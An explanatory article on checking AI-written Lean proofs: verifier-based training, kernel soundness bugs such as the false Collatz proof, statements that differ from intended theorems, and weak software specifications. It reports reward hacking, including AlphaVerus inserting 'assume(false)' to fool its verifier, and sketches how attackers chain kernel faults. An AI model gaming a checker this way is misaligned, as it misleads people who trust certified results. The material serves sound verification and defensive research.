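Suppose a model attempts a theorem eight times and the checker accepts two of the proofs. If an accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common training method compares each score with this average. It makes the two accepted proofs more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six rejected ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so training needs some theorems that the model can already prove occasionally.

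Lean checks the proofs, so no person has to grade them. Freer and Subramanian contrast Lean's clear results with the vague feedback available for informal mathematics. The reward does not depend on whether a proof is easy to follow or whether the theorem is worth proving.

Repeated attempts also make small faults in the trusted base more dangerous. Suppose each attempt to prove a false theorem has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a fault. Over a million independent attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 63%, and training would then reward whatever caused it. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

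Models have already bypassed checkers in simpler ways. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system that writes verified programs, whose model learned to insert the command `assume(false)`. This makes the verifier accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with deliberately deceptive code.

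## Errors in proof checkers and how they are found

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive searches have found no exception. Kumar's proof contained no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it because it exploited a different fault in each.

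### A parameter that the kernel never checked

The fault in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested definition, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special type for lists of trees.

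Some types have a parameter that their contents never mention. A type for measurements might store only a number and take the unit as a parameter, so that nobody can add meters to seconds by mistake. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that when a nested definition used a type like this, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could therefore use an expression that broke Lean's typing rules as the parameter and make the kernel accept a proof of False, the proposition that should have no proof. Because a contradiction implies every statement, the negation of the Collatz conjecture then followed.

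On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False that had nothing to do with Collatz, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

De Moura calls this an implementation bug, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". Lean's logic does not allow the badly typed expression, but the kernel lacked the check that enforces this rule. The developers could therefore repair the kernel by adding the check, and any kernel that fully enforced the rules would have rejected the proof. If the rules had been contradictory, even a kernel that enforced them perfectly would have accepted it.

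Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads users' code checks the parameter. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, meaning code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura considers suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions without relying on other parts of Lean.

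### Why the second checker accepted it too

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust, and it checked the parameter that Lean's kernel missed. However, the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and mishandled projections, which are expressions that pick one component out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. In Kumar's proof, the parameter that Lean's kernel missed contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

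Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

### Other faults found in 2026

Six days before the Collatz fix, the developers repaired another soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways, so the bug did not enable a new kind of attack.

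After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed all of them, and on August 24 de Moura published a second postmortem, about a hunt for kernel soundness bugs. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, people also found seven kernel bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant with a type theory similar to Lean's.

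Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames such problems partly on how much these kernels have to do. Lean's kernel has built-in support for inductive types, and earlier soundness bugs in Rocq came from its kernel's handling of pattern matching in recursive functions. Proof assistants such as HOL Light and Isabelle start from a few axioms and construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction. Paulson, who helped develop Isabelle, acknowledges that it has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, which is a formally verified version of HOL Light.

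A fault outside the kernel can also produce a false theorem. Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, found such a fault in a function that extracts part of a string, while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the entire original string. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

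Lean displayed its usual check marks beside the theorem, but the kernel had followed its rules. The proof relied on compiled code (native evaluation), which adds an extra axiom, and this axiom appeared in the theorem's list of axioms. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after it. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another fault in Lean's runtime, a buffer overflow that its author found by feeding unusual inputs to a verified compression program.

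### What each check can catch

Lean's developers recommend different checks depending on whether the only risk is an honest mistake or the proof might be a deliberate attempt to cheat. The table shows which of the faults described above each check would have stopped.

| Check | Stops | Still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| List the axioms | The text-extraction fault | The kernel is correct and imported libraries are honest |
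| Recheck in a separate process | The bug fixed on July 22 | The same kernel is correct when it runs alone |
| Comparator with Lean's kernel only | The text-extraction fault and the July 22 bug | The trusted statement is right, the sandbox holds, and Lean's kernel is correct |
| Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well | All of these and the Collatz bug | At least one of the two kernels rejects the bad proof |

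Rechecking helps because a file can interfere with Lean while Lean is building it. An older tool, lean4checker, reruns the stored proofs through the kernel. This catches theorems added without a kernel check, but according to Lean's manual, the tool assumes the stored files are well formed, so an attacker could still exploit it with a malformed file. A newer command, `lake check`, exports the proofs in a separate format and rechecks them inside a sandbox, using the official kernel without the software that normally surrounds it.

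Neither method detects a false proof that the official kernel itself accepts. Comparator, which compares a submission with a trusted statement, has the same limitation if it uses only that kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the release note for the Collatz fix, confirms that attackers could exploit the bug even through Comparator.

Comparator also has to be used carefully. *Comparator*, its page in Lean's package directory, Reservoir, tells users not to compile the submission beforehand, because the submission could then secretly change the trusted statement. They must also avoid running Comparator with administrator privileges. With nanoda added, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the Collatz proof got through because the Lean kernel and the old version of nanoda both had errors.

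### How much a second kernel helps

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in 1,000 invalid proofs. If their faults are unrelated, about one invalid proof in a million will pass both. But if one-tenth of the invalid proofs that the first kernel accepts also pass the second, for example because the kernels' programmers made the same mistake, one in 10,000 will pass both, which is 100 times as many.

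Even the higher figure may be too optimistic for a deliberate attack. An attacker can look for a fault in each kernel and combine them in one proof, rather than submitting invalid proofs at random. The Collatz bug made this especially easy because Lean's kernel ignored the parameter, so the attacker could fill it with whatever nanoda would wrongly accept. A second kernel still makes an attack harder, since both kernels must have faults at the same time and those faults must work together. Installing the new version of nanoda would have stopped the Collatz proof.

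Paulson is more skeptical. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake Selsam had found in Lean's kernel. This is good evidence that the two kernels have different weaknesses. But it comes from a deliberate search for bugs, and does not show that nanoda has ever stopped a false theorem that somebody was about to rely on.

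Another checker, lean4lean, offers less protection of this kind because its implementation of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. Lean's manual describes it as independently developed, but its own documentation, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, states that it derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". The similarity is useful, however, to Mario Carneiro, who is using lean4lean to prove that a kernel of this design correctly implements Lean's type theory. The part of the proof about inductive types was still unfinished in August, and de Moura thinks completing it would have exposed the Collatz bug.

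Shared tests can keep different kernels from repeating known mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares kernels, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. One test, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a false rule for calculating with natural numbers. A correct kernel derives the right rule independently and detects the mismatch, while a faulty one might compare the supplied rule with itself and accept a proof of False. The developers have added tests based on the Collatz bug, but tests can only cover mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

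People may also notice a false proof that every kernel accepts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, about whether this safeguard will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes them at least 48 hours to identify as flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

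Max expects models trained on whether Lean accepts their proofs to learn to cheat, as models have in other kinds of training. Thomas expects this too, but thinks false proofs will be easy to expose because they look normal only when viewed in certain ways. For example, when someone writes out the definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas is more worried about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since a language model can produce 100 million lines of code.

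### Kernels with a proof of consistency

In October 2026, Lean began to include two formally verified kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets types as sets and proofs as their elements. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

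The guarantee covers programming mistakes in con-leche itself, such as a missing check, but it has several conditions:

- The set theory used for the model has to be consistent. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite results that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains so after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
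- The official kernel has to have checked con-leche's proof correctly. A fault there could have let a mistaken proof through. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would reduce this risk, but using con-leche would add little, because an inconsistent kernel might accept a false proof of its own consistency.
- Lean's compiler and runtime have to run con-leche correctly. The text-extraction fault and the buffer overflow show that this cannot be taken for granted.

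The second kernel, con-ron, addresses the last condition. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. If both kernels accept a proof, a compiler bug is therefore much less likely to be the reason. However, con-ron relies on con-leche's consistency proof, so running both does not protect against a mistake in that proof or in the set theory.

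Users can run all of these kernels with the command `lake check --paranoid`. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, instead of continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

### Rechecking tens of millions of lines

Con-leche is fast even though it is verified. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But AI systems now write proofs much larger than Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. The project's founder asks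 people to imagine the next trillion lines.

If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need about 33 minutes for 50 million lines, 11 hours for a billion and 15 months for a trillion. This estimate is rough because some lines take much longer to check than others, and it leaves out the time needed to build the proofs and export them for the external kernels. De Moura acknowledges that the current method does not scale to the largest projects, and wants more compact export files and kernels that recheck only what has changed. Rechecking only the changes would save a lot of work, but users would have to trust the record of earlier checks.

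Even where existing tools are fast enough, people do not always use them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from November 12, argues that AI-generated Lean code is valuable evidence only after certain tests. It reports that nobody had yet applied those tests systematically to OpenAI's collection.

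## When the formal statement differs from the intended theorem

A proof checker can work perfectly and still certify something other than the intended theorem, because it checks only the formal statement it is given. A person or an AI system first has to translate the theorem into Lean, and small mistakes in the translation are easy to miss.

### Mistakes involving zero

Xena's November post includes a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. The correct version also requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

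Anyone who tried to prove the faulty version would probably discover the problem, since no valid proof exists. But a sound checker would accept a very short proof of its negation, and a careless reader might conclude that someone had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions under which dividing by zero gives 0 and the square root of −1 is 0.

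Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. A computer search in 1966 found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Suppose someone states in Lean that a counterexample exists by writing a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ + d⁵ − e⁵ = 0, where all five variables are positive natural numbers. Then a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 2 satisfies the equation, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 4 − 32 equals 0. The proof is valid in Lean, but it has no bearing on Euler's conjecture. Moving e⁵ to the other side of the equation fixes the statement.

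Formal statements that are too easy are the greater danger for people who rely on a checker, because they are the ones that get proved. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

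### Four questions about a Lean file

The tests that Xena recommends for AI-generated Lean code answer four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can help with the last three, although the second can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who wrote the post, to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

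The first question requires someone to read the statement and everything it depends on. The post applies it to the results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, in one paper OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI published the Lean code to accompany the papers and had not claimed that it always stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished at the time of release. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

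Even when the right theorem is there, it can be very hard to read. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, and most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. The statement itself is a few lines long, but about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what it means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. (A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is about the geometry of solutions to polynomial equations, rests on more than 10,000 lines.)

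Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so a proof would not expose the mistake.

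Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files on a website written by AI. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that their pages omitted, although nobody had changed the files. Thirteen statements on the website were stronger than the Lean theorems behind them. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed others, but the result illustrates that agreement between kernels is weak evidence on the first question.

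### One verified counterexample and six papers

In December 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which an internal AI model had produced. The model constructed an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A smooth match has to be smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ is continuous in both directions but smooth in only one, because its inverse has a vertical tangent at 0.

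GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the Lean theorem with the six accompanying papers. The Lean theorem states that the conjecture is false, which one exotic sphere is enough to prove. According to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no unfinished steps. The papers also conclude that infinitely many exotic spheres exist and give the exact value of a geometric quantity, the Yamabe invariant. OpenAI's release note says the Lean theorem covers neither of these results.

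The proofs also use different methods. The lead paper distinguishes the spheres using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, whereas the Lean proof counts nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. The Lean proof therefore establishes that the conjecture is false but does not check the lead paper's argument. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that the papers run to about 465 pages and that OpenAI warns some results without a formal proof may have problems.

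### A Lean proof that departs from the written one

A similar gap led to a dispute about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the two prove different intermediate results.

The clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the result of undoing N. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are

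paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. To control the solution itself (m = 0), the paper needs bounds on four derivatives of F and the Lean theorem needs five.

Both versions come from writing F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has s bounded derivatives, each wave has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ. Undoing N can multiply that size by a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ, so the terms in the sum are at most of order (1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺¹⁻ˢ. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the exponent is below −2, which holds for both the paper's s = m + 4 (exponent −3) and the Lean code's s = m + 5 (exponent −4).

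Both choices work, so this mismatch is no reason to think the paper's lemma is wrong. The lemma is about functions with derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth derivative doesn't exclude any of them. But the Lean theorem gives a weaker bound than the paper's, so it doesn't confirm the paper's bound.

A second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version includes an extra quantity, a measure of how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. For one step, the paper cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof needs only a simpler fact.

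Bastounis and colleagues explain that such differences arise because the AI keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the result with the written argument. In a small test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

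Bastounis and colleagues accept that people who only want to know whether a theorem is true don't need the formal and written proofs to match. They need a correct formal statement and a sound checker. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object to treating a successful Lean check as a review of the paper. The distinction matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 or study the paper for its methods.

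The final theorem is also much easier to check against its source than a lemma is. If it is a famous conjecture, many readers already know how it should be stated. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the Lean community prepare trusted statements of open problems, so that everyone can see whether a submission proves the right one. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow pointed out that checking an ordinary lemma in a preprint is considerably harder, and that an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean and written versions are the same, even with an honest and cooperative author.

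### Whether a machine can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can both faithfully translate every mathematical text that can be faithfully translated and recognize every text that can't. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

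The algebra is trivial, but the textbook's sentence assumes that N exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no such N. A translator could still give the undefined N a value by using a standard Lean function that returns the smallest element of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Then N would be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept the equation because both sides equal 4.

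A faithful translator would have to detect this, which is impossible in general. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation in n and nine other unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

A machine that could always tell whether a program stops on a particular input still could not always tell whether a program stops on every input. It could check the inputs one by one and report when it found one on which the program never stops, but if the program stops on every input, the search would continue forever. Bastounis and colleagues build harder versions of this example by alternating "for every" and "there exists", and they prove that there is no limit to how hard the problem can become.

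This is a worst-case result, like the earlier one about rule extraction. It applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "unsure" or one that handles only ordinary theorems. Human mathematicians would face the same problem if they had to give a correct answer for every polynomial. A translator could also add the existence of N as an explicit assumption, so that readers could see the textbook's unstated premise. The theorem therefore does not show that AI translations of real papers are usually wrong, and their error rate has to be measured.

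### How often statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI systems. Their programs look for risky patterns. For example, when they find a subtraction a − b, they try to prove that b is no larger than a, and report the subtraction if they can't. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five collections.

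The 4,833 findings overstate the number of faulty problems because the versions overlap, a single problem can have several findings, and many warnings are false alarms. When the researchers had a language model review the warnings for one collection, ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them. The strongest evidence is the 398 findings with formal proof of a defect. More than half of these (208) come from ProverBench, where many files introduced statements as axioms, which a model could cite instead of proving anything.

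The errors can lower or raise test scores. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven defects, on which two AI provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. In another collection, the original statements were often weaker than the exercises, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

One faulty problem in a third collection described the smallest period of a repeating word by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counted as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No positive period could meet the requirement, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion.

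Experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers in a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. For another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem's inequality, for instance, used the logarithm of a number that had to be at least 2. As written, the theorem allowed the number to be 1, which made the logarithm 0 and the inequality false.

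Browning and colleagues corrected the mistakes before publication and know of none found since. They report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2. By the same date, AI systems had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 journal theorems, although the teams had different budgets and amounts of human help. Lean could check those proofs without anyone reading them if the formal statements were trusted, but there was no comparable way to check that the statements matched the intended theorems.

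Results are worse when AI translates whole books and other AIs check the translation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues recount that one Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as done and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry folder contained only results already in Mathlib. These are two readers' judgments on two books, so they do not give an error rate for the whole project.

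### Testing a statement

Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to try special cases of the definitions and theorems, and to look for a simple proof or disproof. An easy proof of a deep result is a sign that the statement is wrong. The table lists errors that some of these tests can catch.

| Test | Would expose | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try small values | Fermat's Last Theorem with 0 allowed | Errors that affect only large or unusual cases |
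| Look for a very short proof | The fifth-power claim and Erdős Problem 124 | A weaker statement that is still hard to prove |
| Try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions | The smallest-period problem | Assumptions that are consistent but too strong |
| Prove known facts about each definition | A sporadic group with the wrong number of elements | A wrong definition that shares all the tested facts |

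None of these tests compares the Lean statement directly with the paper. Language models can do this, but with uneven results. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It did best when the Lean code used the wrong definition or left out a condition, and worst when the original problem was faulty. The journal audits suggest that newer models are stronger. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to identify each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches after Bastounis and colleagues had pointed it to the right passage.

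*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) tested LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to compare each result in a paper with the Lean code. On 98 items from three projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated some partial formalizations as more complete than they were, while GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful ones as partial. Underrating a formalization takes up a reviewer's time, but overrating it can leave a gap unnoticed. The paper therefore recommends that a person confirm every item the tool marks as formalized before anyone relies on it.

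## Specifications for software and for written policies

Most software, unlike a famous conjecture, has no agreed informal statement to compare with a formal one. Its description may consist of a few sentences and some examples, and people rarely write down requirements that seem obvious, such as rejecting a damaged file without crashing. In the workflow of *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a formal specification must also describe the libraries and services that a program calls, but the paper cautions that not all of these descriptions have formal backing.

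### A verified compression library under attack

Lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib, shows what a proof about ordinary software covers. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude produce it with little guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved its main properties. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress in February 2026. The main theorem is

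decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data under 2³⁰ bytes. The size limit is a leftover from the proof, in which the AI used a step counter and chose a limit large enough to finish. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June show a newer theorem in which the caller sets the maximum output size.

The theorem rules out losing or corrupting data in a round trip, but it does not prove that the whole library is correct. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also does not cover files that other programs compressed. Zlib's tests check such behavior, but only on examples.

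*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified, and told Claude to look for faults. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that run software on many altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory fault in the verified code but exposed two problems outside it.

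- **An overflow in Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. The largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger sums wrap around to 0. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum becomes 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads much more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this.
- **A crash in the archive parser.** This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files, and no theorem covered it. When a header claimed several exabytes of data, the parser tried to reserve that much memory and the program stopped. The standard unzip program first compares the claimed size with the actual file.

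The overflow was a fault in the trusted base, and the crash violated a requirement that nobody had specified. The clean result for the verified code is also partly due to Lean. Claude credited Lean's type system, which rules out many memory faults. The round-trip theorem does not apply to damaged files.

Researchers saw a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but none in its verified optimization stages. CompCert took experts years to build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks.

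### Specifications that useless programs satisfy

A specification is weak if it accepts programs that nobody would want. Suppose an engineer is specifying a function that sorts a list of numbers, and starts with the requirement that the output is in order. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those above it.

| Requirement added | Useless program that still passes | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
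|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | [ ] |
| It has the same length as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| It contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | [3, 3, 3] |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | None | Only [1, 3, 3] passes |

The last version determines the output completely but does not limit the running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would pass, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Running time can also be a security problem. In de Moura's example, an AI rewrites an encryption library so that its timing depends on the secret key. The outputs are all correct, so only a separate specification about timing would expose the leak.

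ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a realistic case. The author wrote a Lean decompressor for the Zstandard format, which uses a table of numbered states to decode symbols. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the function that builds the table:

1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states.
3. Every step from a state leads to a valid state.
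4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These properties are useful because fast decoders rely on them. However, none depends on row order, so a shuffled table would satisfy all four and still decode real files wrongly. The author also compared the function's output with three sample tables from the format's official description, which would probably catch such a mistake. Before language models could write proofs, this kind of work took a very long time. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

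To avoid many weak specifications, De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct, having an AI write a fast one, and proving that both always give the same output. The slow program specifies the output for every input, but the fast program will have any mistake that the slow one has.

Specifications can also be too strict. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a task in which a program must find the k most frequent numbers in a list. The formal specification broke ties by which number came first, although this was not part of the intended task. Aristotle proved that the program did not meet the specification by using the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which both 4 and 1 appear twice.

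### How well AI writes specifications and proofs

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced 189 Lean tasks that test code, specifications and proofs separately. The best general-purpose model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a good specification for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in one attempt.

To score a specification, VERINA uses both provers and tests. In one task, a function removes the element at position 2 (counting from 0) from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject three wrong outputs:

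- 1, 2, 4, which is too short
- 2, 2, 4, 5, which changes an element before the gap
- 1, 2, 4, 4, which changes an element after it

A specification that left out one of these requirements would probably accept one of the wrong outputs. But a typical task has only 12 such negative tests, so some weak specifications can still pass. *VeriScale* (2026) therefore used AI to write deliberately wrong programs and expanded VERINA's tests more than 83-fold.

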